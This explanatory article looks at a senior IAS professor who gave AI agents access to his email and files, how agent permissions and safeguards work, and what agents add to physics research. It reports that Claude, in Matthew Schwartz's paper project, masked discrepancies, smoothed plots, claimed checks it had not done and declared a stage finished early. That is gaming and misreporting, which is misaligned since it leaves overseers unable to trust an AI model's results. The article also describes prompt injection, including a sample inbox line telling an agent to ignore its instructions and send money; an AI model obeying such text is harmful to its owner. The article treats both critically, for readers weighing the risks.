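# The Institute for Advanced Study professor who gave an AI agent his email, files and computer

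## AI agents and the access they are given

In an episode of Cool Worlds Lab's *Cool Worlds Podcast* dated 1 February 2026, the astronomer David Kipping described a meeting he had attended that week at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. A senior astrophysics professor, whom Kipping does not name, said he had given AI agents full access to his email, files and computer. When someone asked about privacy, the professor answered that the advantage was so large that losing his privacy did not matter.

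The IAS is an independent research institute, separate from Princeton University, and has no students. It pays a small permanent faculty and a larger number of visiting members to do research of their own choosing. Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel and Robert Oppenheimer worked there. Kipping was a visitor from Columbia University in New York, where he is a professor and leads the Cool Worlds Lab, which studies planets around other stars. He also runs a YouTube channel called Cool Worlds.

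An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, write and take actions as well as answer questions. What it can do depends on the permissions its owner grants. The professor gave his agent access to his email, files and computer, which is about as broad as permissions get.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If an astronomer asks it how to fix a plot, it can supply the corrected code, but somebody still has to open the file and paste the code in. A model can do this kind of work itself if it has tools, which are functions it can call to search a mailbox, open a file, run a program or click on a web page. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term "agentic harness" for the software around the model, which supplies the tools and manages the text the model receives. The model names a tool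 and what to do with it, the harness carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the task is complete.

An astrophysicist might ask an AI agent, in a single request, to find a referee's email about a paper, correct the plot the referee complained about, and draft a reply.

1. The model reads the request and calls the mail-search tool with the name of the journal. The harness returns a list of messages.
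2. The model opens the likeliest message. The referee objects that the error bars in one figure look too small.
3. The model searches the project folder for the script that draws the figure, and reads it.
4. It finds that the script plots the wrong column of the data table, and edits the line.
5. It runs the script, which stops with an error because a data file has moved. The model reads the error message, finds the file, corrects the path and runs the script again.
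6. It checks the new figure, writes a reply and saves it as a draft. With nothing left to do, it reports back to the user and the loop ends.

The user asked for an outcome and never mentioned a missing data file. The model chose each step based on the previous one, and Anthropic notes that a run can chain dozens of such actions. The permissions a user grants at the start therefore cover steps that nobody has worked out yet. The user can interrupt at any point if he is watching.

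### Kinds of permission

The steps above draw on different permissions, and they differ a good deal in how much damage a mistake can do.

| Permission | Use in the example | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Find the referee's report | The mailbox stays as it was, but a copy of the text has left it |
| Send mail | None, as the reply stays a draft | No |
| Read files | Find the script and the data | Same as for reading mail |
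| Change files | Correct the script | Usually, from a snapshot or a backup |
| Run commands | Redraw the figure | Depends on the command |
| Use stored passwords and logged-in accounts | None, unless the agent also submits the revised paper | Depends on the site, and for a payment or a submission often not |

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, draws its main distinction between read tools, which let the model see content, and write tools, which let it take actions. Anthropic considers write tools riskier, but reading also has a drawback. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that when Claude fetches mail through a Google account, the text goes to Anthropic's servers and stays there with the conversation until the user deletes it.

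Changes to files are the easiest to reverse. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can go back to the earlier version. The snapshots cover only files, so the user cannot use them to restore a remote database or recall an email.

Permission to run commands can include most of the other permissions in the table, because a single command can read a file, delete a folder or upload data. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that a rule against reading a certain file applies to the agent's own file tools and to familiar commands for displaying a file, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Similarly, blocking the agent's browsing tool does not cut it off from the network if it can still run a download command. Allowing commands and forbidding everything else therefore does little to restrict the agent unless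 the operating system enforces the ban.

Stored passwords and logged-in accounts also widen an agent's access. A browser keeps its owner signed in to a bank, a journal's submission system or a university payroll page. An agent that works in that browser is signed in too, and the website cannot easily detect that the owner is not at the keyboard.

### Three ways to grant access

The most orderly way to give an agent access is through an account connector, which links it to one online service. The user picks Gmail from a list, signs in with Google and accepts the permissions, which takes a few minutes according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*. The connector gives the agent a fixed set of actions. As of late 2026, Claude's Google connectors can search and read mail, write drafts, send, reply and forward, and they can share, move or trash files in Google Drive. However,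 the Gmail connector shows the model only that a message has an attachment, not what is in it, so the agent in the example at step 2 could not read a referee's report that arrived as a PDF.

By contrast, a program that runs under the user's own login can do what the user can do, because the operating system treats it like any other program the user has started. Anthropic says Claude Code can run "any command you could run" in the terminal, the window in which a user types commands. A command can get at the user's mail without a separate grant of access if the mail program keeps its messages on the disk, or if a script on the machine holds a password for the mail server. Claude Code's file tools stay within the folder where the user started the program, and need permission to go outside it when the user has chosen to approve actions by hand. But Anthropic notes in its security documentation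 that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can.

The third route is control of the screen. The agent takes screenshots, moves the pointer, clicks and types, so it can work in programs that have no connector. This is the slowest and most error-prone of the three routes, and Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes it as the last resort, after a connector and then a browser. It also restricts the agent the least. The model sees whatever is visible in the apps it is allowed to use, including other people's messages. Claude asks before it uses each new app, but clicking a link in an approved mail program can still open a browser the user has not approved.

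People grant all this access because useful tasks often involve several programs. Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) records an example that Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, gave in a July 2025 interview. To book a restaurant for a group of friends, an agent needs the calendar to find a time, the browser to find the restaurant, the credit card to reserve the table, and the contacts and messages to tell everyone. Whittaker compared this to "root" access, the deepest level of permission on a computer, which she called the master key to the house. She said she was using the term loosely, since many agents do not technically have root access. The distinction makes little practical difference to a professor, because an ordinary login already opens his mail, drafts and data, even though it cannot alter the core of the operating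 system.

### Prompt injection and the usual safeguards

Step 2 of the example has a weakness because the referee's words enter the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model has to determine which to follow. *Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads in an email or other material and treats as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an inbox message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000 to a stranger's account.

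According to Anthropic, an attack of this kind requires an agent that can read material from sources its owner doesn't trust and can take actions that could harm the owner. If either condition is missing, the attack becomes much harder. An agent with full access to a mailbox and a computer always meets both, since anyone who knows the address can send it email. Anthropic trains its models to recognize these attacks and scans incoming content for them, but still tells users that the chance of a successful attack is not zero.

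The other safeguards limit what an agent can do after it has gone wrong, for whatever reason.

An *approval prompt* is a request for the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. How well it protects the user depends on how carefully the user reads it.

A *sandbox* is a closed area of a computer in which an agent can work without reaching other files or the open network. According to a University of Vermont guide for its staff, Claude Code itself checks permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the core of the operating system enforces the sandbox, so the boundary holds whatever a command tries to do. Claude Code's sandbox covers commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tool for reading files or control of the screen.

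*Least privilege* is the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* applies the rule to folders, and recommends connecting only those the task requires and keeping financial records, passwords and personal documents out of them. For the referee's plot, the agent would get one project folder and permission to search mail but not send it, instead of full access.

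### The tools in January 2026

*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, a retelling of Kipping's episode on the programmers' site DEV Community, names Claude and Cursor as the professor's main tools. Cursor was a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It showed each change as a "diff" of the old and new lines, so a programmer could check the edit before keeping it. Claude Code ran in a terminal and needed less attention because it could split a job among several sub-agents and work through the parts on its own.

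Versions of Claude Code from before the summer of 2026 started by default in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, in which the agent reads files in its folder freely but asks before most edits, commands and network requests. Users could reduce the prompts by permanently approving a type of command, or skip nearly all of them by choosing a mode that Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines.

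Mail was more restricted still, as Claude's Gmail connector in December 2025 could search and read messages but not create or change them, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. Claude Code and Cowork gained control of the screen only on 23 March 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer*. The standard settings therefore did not give a user of Anthropic's tools full access in January. He had to set it up himself, for example by turning off the prompts and letting the agent run scripts under his own login, or by adding a mail connector from another developer.

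### Default permissions in late 2026

The standard settings have since moved some way towards the professor's. The largest change is that a second model, the classifier, now reviews most actions by default in place of the user. It blocks actions that go beyond the request or seem to come from hostile text, and lets the rest proceed. Claude Code made this "auto mode" the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and it is the default on every plan in current versions. Auto mode started to become the default in most other Claude apps in late October.

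Claude Cowork, which does office work such as sorting files and writing reports, has narrower access than Claude Code. It runs commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and its file tools reach only the folders the user has connected. Screen control is off until the user switches it on. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* says that Cowork prompts the user before the agent permanently deletes a file, although this protection does not cover deletions made through screen control.

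Anthropic's guides do not make it clear enough whether Cowork asks before sending an email. According to the guide to the Google connectors, Claude asks for approval before each message by default. According to the Cowork guide, however, a tool marked "needs approval" runs without asking in auto mode unless the automated check flags the action as risky. Together, the guides suggest that Cowork can send an email under the user's name without a prompt. To prevent this, Anthropic offers an "always ask" setting for individual tools, which was still rolling out in November, and gives sending email as its example.

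OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on the sandbox. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* in June 2026, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the current project folder without asking. Network access is off, and Codex must ask before using the network or working outside the folder. These requests go to the user, who can hand them to an automated reviewer. A setting called full access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI marks it "not recommended", and the option that turns it on has the word "dangerously" in its name.

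## Kipping's account of the professor's arrangement

The professor seems to have given his agents nearly full access in January 2026, when the standard settings of Anthropic's tools still allowed much less. Almost all the evidence for this comes from a single podcast episode, in which Kipping, speaking alone, described a meeting he had sat in on. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, a retelling on DEV Community, is the most detailed written version of the episode and the source of most of the details below. It is based on Kipping's account and not the professor's own, so the professor's remarks have passed through two people.

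### The meeting

Kipping writes in a short note on the Cool Worlds Podcast episode list that he had spent the week visiting the IAS and that one meeting "shook me so much I felt compelled to make this special episode". That puts the meeting in the last days of January. (The DEV Community post wrongly gives the year as 2025.) The podcast normally has a guest and had been appearing about once a month, but this episode has no guest and came four days after the previous one, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kipping was describing something he had heard a few days earlier at most, so he had little time to forget or check it.

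According to the DEV Community retelling, Kipping had come to Princeton to give an astronomy colloquium, and the next day he walked into a meeting the professor had called to discuss what AI is doing to science. About thirty people came, including people who wrote Enzo, Illustris and Gadget, which cosmologists use to simulate how galaxies form. The meeting consisted of a forty-minute presentation, comments from a historian over Zoom, and then an open discussion. There were no cameras, and people laughed when the historian said that this was a historic moment and that somebody should document it.

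The professor had come to persuade his colleagues. He opened with the claim that AI writes code an order of magnitude better than people do, and he estimated that AI could do about 90% of his own intellectual work. The retelling concludes that the meeting was meant to get a group of researchers to adopt the tools quickly. That purpose affects how to read his other remarks, because someone recommending a tool to colleagues has a reason to play down its drawbacks. He may also have spoken more bluntly in a closed room than he would have in writing.

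### What the agents could reach

In the retelling, the professor gave his agents "complete control of his digital life", including email, files, servers and calendars. BitDegree's *AI Takes Over Research Tasks, Scientists Voice New Fears*, a shorter item on a site about cryptocurrency, also describes a physicist who let the tools manage his email, files and calendar events.

Servers appear only in the longer version, and access to them would let the agent do much more damage. Astrophysicists run large simulations on servers and store the output there, often for a whole collaboration, so a wrong command can destroy other people's work as well as the professor's own.

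The retelling's author also calls the arrangement "root access, in Unix terms". Some paragraphs later, "I gave it root access to my servers" appears in quotation marks, as though somebody at the meeting had said it, but it looks like the author's own gloss. Administrators of a shared research machine normally keep root to themselves, though an agent could do plenty of damage with the professor's ordinary login.

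It is not known whether the agents could send mail without asking the professor first. "Complete control" would include sending, while "manage" might mean only sorting messages and drafting replies. Claude's Gmail connector could not yet send mail, but retellings of Kipping's account do not explain how the professor connected his mailbox.

Several other details are missing that a security specialist would ask about first:

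- whether he left approval prompts on, and for which actions
- whether the agents worked on his everyday computer or on a separate one
- whether he kept backups that the agents could not reach
- whether the mailbox was his IAS account, a private one or both
- whether the IAS knew about the arrangement or had a policy on it

The phrase "access to my email and files" could describe a fairly cautious arrangement or a reckless one, depending on the answers. If the agents read all his mail but saved their replies as drafts and worked on a copy of his files, a failure would mean that some text had leaked. If they could send and delete on the live accounts with the prompts off, they could send a false message to a journal editor or lose a data set.

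### Tools, cost and the growth of trust

Besides Claude and Cursor, the professor kept OpenAI's GPT as a backup. He spent hundreds of dollars of his own money on subscriptions each month. The retelling puts a basic subscription at $20 a month, so he must have had the expensive plans, or several of them. It also estimates that a PhD student costs about $100,000 a year, including salary, health insurance and tuition. Even $500 a month is only $6,000 a year, which suggests that money was the smaller part of what the professor gave up.

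The fact that the professor paid personally suggests that the accounts were in his own name. If so, the AI companies' terms for individual customers would apply, rather than a contract that the IAS had negotiated. But the IAS may have had some arrangement that Kipping did not mention.

The professor developed this trust gradually. He told the meeting that he had spent an enormous amount of time on trial and error, including hours of shouting at the model in capital letters. He started with Cursor because its diffs showed him each edit. As he came to trust the results, he felt that checking every change slowed him down, so he moved to Claude, which worked without showing him each one.

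The change of tool may not explain the change in oversight. Claude Code still asked before most edits unless the user told it not to, so if the professor no longer saw each change, he had probably cut back the prompts himself. He could also have decided to check less while still using Cursor. He may have switched simply because Claude did the work better. The retelling's author concludes from his case that the most sophisticated users will switch transparency off, but measurements of how closely people supervise agents are better evidence for a general claim than one professor's history.

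His trust rested on long experience with the tools, which had failed often enough to make him lose his temper. A user learns a lot from this kind of experience about common failures, such as code that does not run, but much less about rare ones. If an agent completes 1,000 similar tasks without a serious accident, the user can be about 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3 in 1,000. At a rate just under that limit, an agent that does 50 tasks a day would still have a serious accident every week or so. The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, which is no longer true if somebody sends the agent a hostile email.

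### Using one model to check another

The professor still did some checking. He would solve a problem in Cursor, check it in Claude and then discuss the result in GPT. How much this protects him depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get one answer in ten wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same question about once in a hundred times, and even then their answers will often differ, which alerts him to a problem. But if they have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, they will be wrong together one time in ten, and their agreement will not be evidence that the answer is right.

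The DEV Community author raises this worry with the example of an integral that three models all evaluate using the same flawed approximation. The author describes the method as a review by three neural networks but misses that Cursor's users could choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic. If the professor had Cursor set to Claude, then checking its work in Claude meant asking a model to review itself.

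Kipping gave an example of a stronger check. Mathematica, the standard program for symbolic mathematics, had failed on an integral he needed, but ChatGPT 5.2 produced a solution with all the steps. He then confirmed the answer numerically. A numerical check does not depend on what language models have learned, so it can catch an error that they all share.

Comparing answers protects the professor only against wrong answers. A second model checking a calculation will not detect that the first one deleted a folder or forwarded a message along the way. The actions of an agent with access to email and files need checking as much as its results do, and nothing in the account suggests that the professor had a way to check the actions.

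### His answers on privacy, terms of service and ethics

Somebody at the meeting asked the professor about privacy and whether he had at least read the terms of service. In the DEV Community version, he replied that he did not care and added, "The advantage is so large that the loss of privacy is irrelevant." In BitDegree's version, he dismissed concerns about data access and said the practical benefits outweighed the risks.

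Anyone who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks must have at least a rough idea of how large the risks are, and would change his mind if they turned out to be much larger, whereas someone who thinks the loss is irrelevant has no need to estimate it. The first position is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning and could well be right for some people and some mailboxes. The second is hard to defend, because for any realistic advantage, some loss would be too big.

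Neither version records whether he had read the terms. They would have covered how long a company keeps the text its models receive, whether it trains on that text, and when its staff may look at it. If he had not read them, he did not know how much privacy he was giving up when he called the loss acceptable.

When the discussion then turned to ethics, people raised job losses, energy use, the climate, and the concentration of power among billionaires. The professor acknowledged all of these concerns but again answered that the advantage was too great for him to care. According to the DEV Community author, Kipping summed up the mood in the room as "ethics be damned".

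The answer works less well here than it does for privacy, because the professor can decide to give up some of his own privacy for faster research, but he cannot decide for someone else that his faster research makes up for the loss of their job. His best reply is that one person's subscriptions hardly affect employment or the climate, so he would lose a lot by abstaining and nobody else would gain much. That is a reasonable argument about harms that millions of users cause together, but it does not cover the people who write to him, whose messages his agents read because he alone chose to let them.

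Kipping also compared AI to the forbidden fruit, saying that a laboratory that refuses it will fall behind one that takes a bite. BitDegree reports that many at the meeting thought scientists needed these tools to stay competitive. Any benefit that comes from being ahead of other researchers shrinks as they adopt the same tools, while everyone's mail and files stay exposed. A researcher could therefore have good reason to give an agent full access and still wish that nobody in the field did.

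Neither retelling mentions anyone asking about security, such as what would happen if an agent made a mistake or if a stranger sent an email that tricked it. The questions about privacy and terms of service concern what an AI company may do with the professor's data when everything works as intended. He could therefore have been wrong about the arrangement even if he was entirely right about the AI companies.

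### Screening applicants

The professor also used AI to help screen graduate applicants. He said it assisted him but did not make the decisions. He called the outcome the best of his career and said it was faster, more accurate and more reliable.

This part of the story is odd because the IAS has no students. The professor may have been helping with admissions at a university, or the retelling's author may have misunderstood a remark about applicants for research positions at the IAS. Kipping's exact words would probably resolve this, but the retelling does not quote them.

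He also judged the results early. The speed of a screening process is clear at once, but judging its accuracy is harder because it takes years to learn whether the chosen applicants become good scientists, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. He could fairly have said that the AI's rankings matched his own judgment, or that it noticed things he had missed. Either would be useful, but both measure the AI against the professor's opinion. Using AI to screen applications also affects people who had no say in the arrangement, since an application contains grades, personal statements and confidential letters from referees.

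### The show of hands

According to the DEV Community retelling, when the professor described what he had given his agents, roughly a third of the room raised their hands to say that they did the same. This is the most striking detail in the retelling, because it would mean that the professor was not eccentric, but it is also one of the most weakly supported.

A third of thirty people is ten, but both numbers are estimates. If 25 to 35 people were in the room and between a quarter and two-fifths of them raised a hand, the count could be from 6 to 14.

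The bigger problem is that nobody has reported the question. In the retelling, the hands go up directly after a passage that covers both the access the professor had granted and the tools he used. The people who raised their hands could have meant any of the following:

- that they had given agents full control of their email, files and servers
- that they had given an agent some access, perhaps to one folder of code
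- that they used Claude or Cursor

The last of these would have been ordinary among people who write simulation codes. The first would have been surprising, given the effort it then took to set up. The author describes the response as "us too", which fits all three.

The room was also not a fair sample of astrophysicists, because the people in it were all at one elite institute and had chosen to attend a meeting about AI called by an enthusiast. Even if they had been a random sample of thirty and had all understood the question in the same way, ten raised hands would have been consistent with a true share of anywhere from about a fifth to a half of the profession.

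People also answer differently in front of colleagues. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature in *Science* about AI in astrophysics, gives an example. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was among the most sceptical of the technology in a group discussion there. The next day, in his office, he told Sokol that he could turn many of the things he discusses with students into a prompt and get results much faster. He hadn't said this in the group because students were present. At the IAS, the pressure could have worked in either direction. Junior researchers may have wanted to look up to date in front of a senior professor, while others may have preferred not to admit that an AI agent was reading their mail.

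The same caution applies to the silence after the professor's claim about coding, when nobody raised a hand to disagree. People may have stayed silent because it is easy to let a senior colleague's opening line pass. In the discussion Sokol attended, astrophysicists argued loudly over whether AI agents have any taste in choosing scientific problems and whether their statistics can be trusted.

### How the story changed as it spread

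The news site Decrypt had covered the episode by 6 February, according to a copy on the crypto exchange MEXC's site. By then, a clip of Kipping had more than 675,000 views. Many people must have learned of the story from the clip or from articles about it, and the versions differ.

| Point | *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* | BitDegree |
|---|---|---|
| Who presented | One senior professor | The participants |
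| What the agents had | Complete control of email, files, servers and calendars | The job of managing email, files and calendar events |
| The answer on privacy | The loss is irrelevant | The benefits outweigh the risks |
| Other users | A third of the room raised their hands | Some researchers use the tools for tasks such as email |
| Kipping's worry about the future | A world "where everything is just magic, fantasy" | A world "where everything around me is just magic" |

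In the last row, both articles put the words in quotation marks and attribute them to Kipping. He may have made the point twice, but more likely at least one of the writers was paraphrasing. If the retelling paraphrases Kipping inside quotation marks, even though anyone can play back his words, then the professor's sentence about privacy is probably a paraphrase too. Kipping was also presumably quoting the professor from memory. The gist, that the professor thought the advantage mattered far more than his privacy, is therefore safer to rely on than the word "irrelevant".

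The claims also grew broader. In the DEV Community version, the 90% figure is the professor's guess about his own work, and he allowed that the true number might be 60 or 99. Decrypt's article presented it as something "the scientists" acknowledged about modern research in general. A reader who saw only that article would think that a group of leading astrophysicists had agreed on the estimate.

### How far to trust the account

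Kipping is a good witness in several respects. He spoke under his own name within days of the meeting, and about thirty people could have contradicted him. He understands the subject and has used neural networks to study the stability of planets around double stars. He uses chatbots for proofreading, debugging and literature searches, but does not consider himself a power user. He had no obvious reason to make the professor sound more extreme than he was, except that startling stories attract podcast listeners.

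The main reason for caution is Kipping's state of mind. He says the meeting shook him because he heard other people voice thoughts he had taken for private worries. Someone in that state can easily remember the people who agreed and forget those who were unconcerned. His impression that "everybody was saying the same thing", as BitDegree quotes him, is therefore weaker evidence than his report of a specific answer to a specific question.

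Sokol's article gives Kipping's account some outside support. Sokol names the IAS among the major institutions that have "rushed to hold meetings" on language models and AI agents in science, and found astrophysicists elsewhere handing over literature searches, coding and proposal writing to Claude and Codex. A meeting like the one Kipping describes was therefore quite normal for early 2026. But the article does not mention Kipping or the professor, or report what anyone said at the IAS.

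The IAS, the professor and the other people in the room do not appear to have responded publicly, and Kipping does not appear to have corrected or expanded his account. Their silence proves little, because the professor would have to identify himself to object, and the others may feel they shouldn't discuss a closed meeting. Because Kipping withheld the name, nobody outside the room can ask the professor what his agents were allowed to do.

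The meeting very likely took place, and a senior professor there very likely described giving agents broad access to his work and dismissed the question of privacy. It is much less certain that the access amounted to complete control, and the show of hands is almost no evidence of how common such arrangements are. Readers can judge the professor's argument without settling any of this, because it depends mainly on the size of the advantage, and he gave the meeting only his own impression of that.

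## How large the advantage is: a physics paper written with Claude

The best record of what an agent can add to a physicist's work is an account by Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, of supervising Claude through a complete research paper in the last two weeks of December 2025. Anthropic published it in March 2026. Schwartz visited the IAS in January, and he writes that it held an "emergency meeting" about language models soon afterwards. The timing fits the meeting Kipping attended, although Schwartz may mean a different one.

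### The calculation and the method

When electrons and positrons collide, physicists describe the shape of the resulting spray of particles with a number called the C-parameter. The theory of the strong nuclear force predicts how often each value should occur, but only by approximation. At one kink in the distribution, the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations produce nonsense. Schwartz wanted a correct prediction there. He considered the problem suitable for a second-year graduate student because the methods existed and the goal was clear. He was also confident that he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step.

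He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then tried coaching Claude, allowing himself only to type instructions. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on answers from GPT and Gemini.

The three models proposed plans, and Schwartz had them merge these into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.5, worked through the tasks in a project folder and wrote a summary file for each one so it could look up earlier results. It also compiled an old Fortran program that simulates collisions and compared its output with the theory. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, although Claude once reported finishing a stage after only 7 of its 14 tasks. By the end of the third day, Schwartz had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.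 The paper went through more than 110 drafts before it came out on 5 January 2026.

### What Claude got wrong

Schwartz read the professional-looking early draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. He also found several similar problems.

| What Claude did | How the error came to light |
|---|---|
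| Hid a discrepancy in a formula | Schwartz questioned a term that looked wrong, and Claude admitted to "masking the problem" |
| Left out part of the uncertainty in a plot because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve | Schwartz found the plot too good to be true, after Claude's own checks had stopped finding errors |
| Built the paper on a formula copied from a different physical system | Schwartz spent hours tracing the fault to one component |
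| Wrote a "verification" that used coefficients not in the paper | Schwartz challenged the document |
| Simplified a formula until it merely returned its own input | Hours of debugging |

The copied formula was the most serious mistake, because every later result depended on it. Schwartz told Claude in a couple of sentences to derive the faulty component again from first principles, and Claude did so correctly. Nearly all the human effort went into working out what to tell it. Getting the results right took about a week, while Claude's first pass had taken a few hours.

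Schwartz also used the professor's method of checking one model with another. It helped, and GPT solved an integral that Claude then used in the paper. But he found a few places where Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed the same terms. Asking Claude to check itself was even less reliable, because it would say it had verified something it had not looked at, or stop after finding one error.

A professor who gives an agent work he could do himself can catch errors like these, though doing so takes time. Schwartz had chosen his problem for that reason. On a problem outside his field, a false result would have looked just as convincing, and he would have been less able to catch it.

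### The time saved

Schwartz estimates that the project, which took two weeks with Claude, would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a graduate student. He concludes that Claude sped up his research tenfold. His estimate for working without AI implies a speedup of about six to eleven times, so tenfold is towards the top of that range. The comparison with a student gives a much larger factor, but it partly reflects the time it takes to train someone.

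Nobody can check the estimate, because the project was never done without Claude. It also compares calendar time, and a professor probably has fewer other duties in late December than in an ordinary month. But his rules prohibited quick corrections by hand, so someone free to make them might have finished sooner.

A tenfold gain on one project does not mean ten times as many papers. By March, Schwartz was using language models in all of his research and typically had four or five projects running at once. He says he was attempting harder problems and that most of these attempts failed. That may well be a good use of his time, but it makes the gain harder to measure.

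Anthropic sells Claude and chose to publish this account, and it would have had little reason to publish a similar project that failed. Schwartz is also an enthusiast. In a talk that month, he predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, *Physics World*). But he also gives a long list of Claude's failures, which would be unusual in an advertisement, and other physicists can check the paper. There is good evidence that Claude did most of the technical work on a real paper, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the saving.

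### What access the work needed

Claude had a project folder, published papers to work from and the ability to run commands. Schwartz describes nothing that required his email, his calendar or the rest of his files. He even passed text between models himself, copying it from one website to another. Claude Code could probably have reached more of his computer, but the project didn't use that access.

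Access did matter up to a point. Schwartz calls the move from chat websites to Claude Code, which can work with files and run terminal commands, "the real phase transition". A physicist who refused to let an agent touch any file would have lost much of the benefit. This supports giving an agent the project's files, but the professor's argument has to justify broader access.

The professor weighed the whole advantage of AI against the whole loss of privacy, when he should have asked what each permission added. If access to a project folder provides a large gain and access to the mailbox adds only a little convenience, he can get the large gain without opening the mailbox. Mail access might still be worth something. If he spends ten hours a week on correspondence, an agent that halves that would save him five. An agent that sees everything also needs less explanation, since it can find the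 referee's report and the relevant data itself. Those are reasonable benefits, but Schwartz's experiment does not measure them, and an agent allowed to read mail and draft replies, but not send them, would provide most of them.

### How much time other scientists save

Surveys find much smaller gains than Schwartz's. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and the reported saving averaged just under seven hours a week. That average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the figure for all scientists may be lower.

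Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week means doing the same work in 38, which is about 1.2 times as fast. That is valuable but far short of tenfold. Much of the difference is probably because many scientists run experiments, and a language model cannot make cells grow faster. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of those surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Theoretical astrophysicists have fewer such delays, so the professor could easily gain more than the average.

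Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

OpenAI's researchers found a larger effect in a more enthusiastic group. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports the results of a survey of 251 of them. The respondents estimated that AI made them almost twice as fast at research tasks, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% said the need to check or correct answers limited its value. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the estimates, arguing that people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts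 are worse.

Anthropic's own study, *How scientists use Claude* (2026), reaches a similar figure by a different method. It analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the researchers combined these data with a survey of 528 researchers and an economic model. In their scenario, the abilities of current models roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that requires no physical work, output would rise at most 15- or 16-fold. They present these numbers as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

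There appears to be no survey of whether scientists give agents access to their email or files, or of what they gain by it. The nearest evidence is that data analysis made up 48% of the research sessions in Claude Code. For that work, an agent needs access to data but usually not to the owner's email.

### What models can calculate, and the 90% estimate

In January the professor guessed that AI could do 90% of his intellectual work. Models have become much more capable since then, particularly at calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. An expert in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. One problem requires the solver to simulate a fluid flowing over a flat plate in three dimensions and measure the patterns that develop in the flow.

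OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems without hints, for an average of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but closer inspection showed that the errors were in the experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra did considerably more than Schwartz could get Claude to do in December 2025, although these problems are also much shorter than his paper.

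Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did almost as well on the test without web access as with it. Each solved 46 problems in a sandbox whose only internet connection was to the model itself. With web search, Opus 5.5 again solved 46 and Astra solved three more, a difference that could be chance because each agent ran the full set only once in each setting. Neither agent had access to anyone's mailbox or personal files in either setting.

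Chandra and colleagues point out that a well-posed calculation comes late in a research project, after somebody has found a question worth asking and turned it into something calculable. In their experience, agents tend to suggest dull problems and are poor at switching to a simpler question when the original is too hard. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after Schwartz in March, likewise called asking questions "the essence of being a good physicist".

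Agents do much worse when they have to manage a whole project. You, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierPhysics*, built 56 tasks from research that physicists had done themselves. The agent receives the sort of brief a senior scientist might give at the start of a project, and has to plan the research, carry it out and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement the task's author considers essential. They tested 22 models and gave each setup three attempts at every task. No setup passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. The best agents' main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, more than gaps in their knowledge of physics. But the agents had no supervisor to correct them, and Schwartz's project shows how much a supervisor can add.

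These results don't directly test the 90% figure, because it is unclear what the professor was counting. He may have been right even in January if he meant that AI could take part in 90% of his tasks. But if he meant that he could hand over 90% of his work and trust the results, Schwartz's experience a month earlier suggests that he was too optimistic. By late 2026, the figure is well supported for calculation but still too high for research as a whole.

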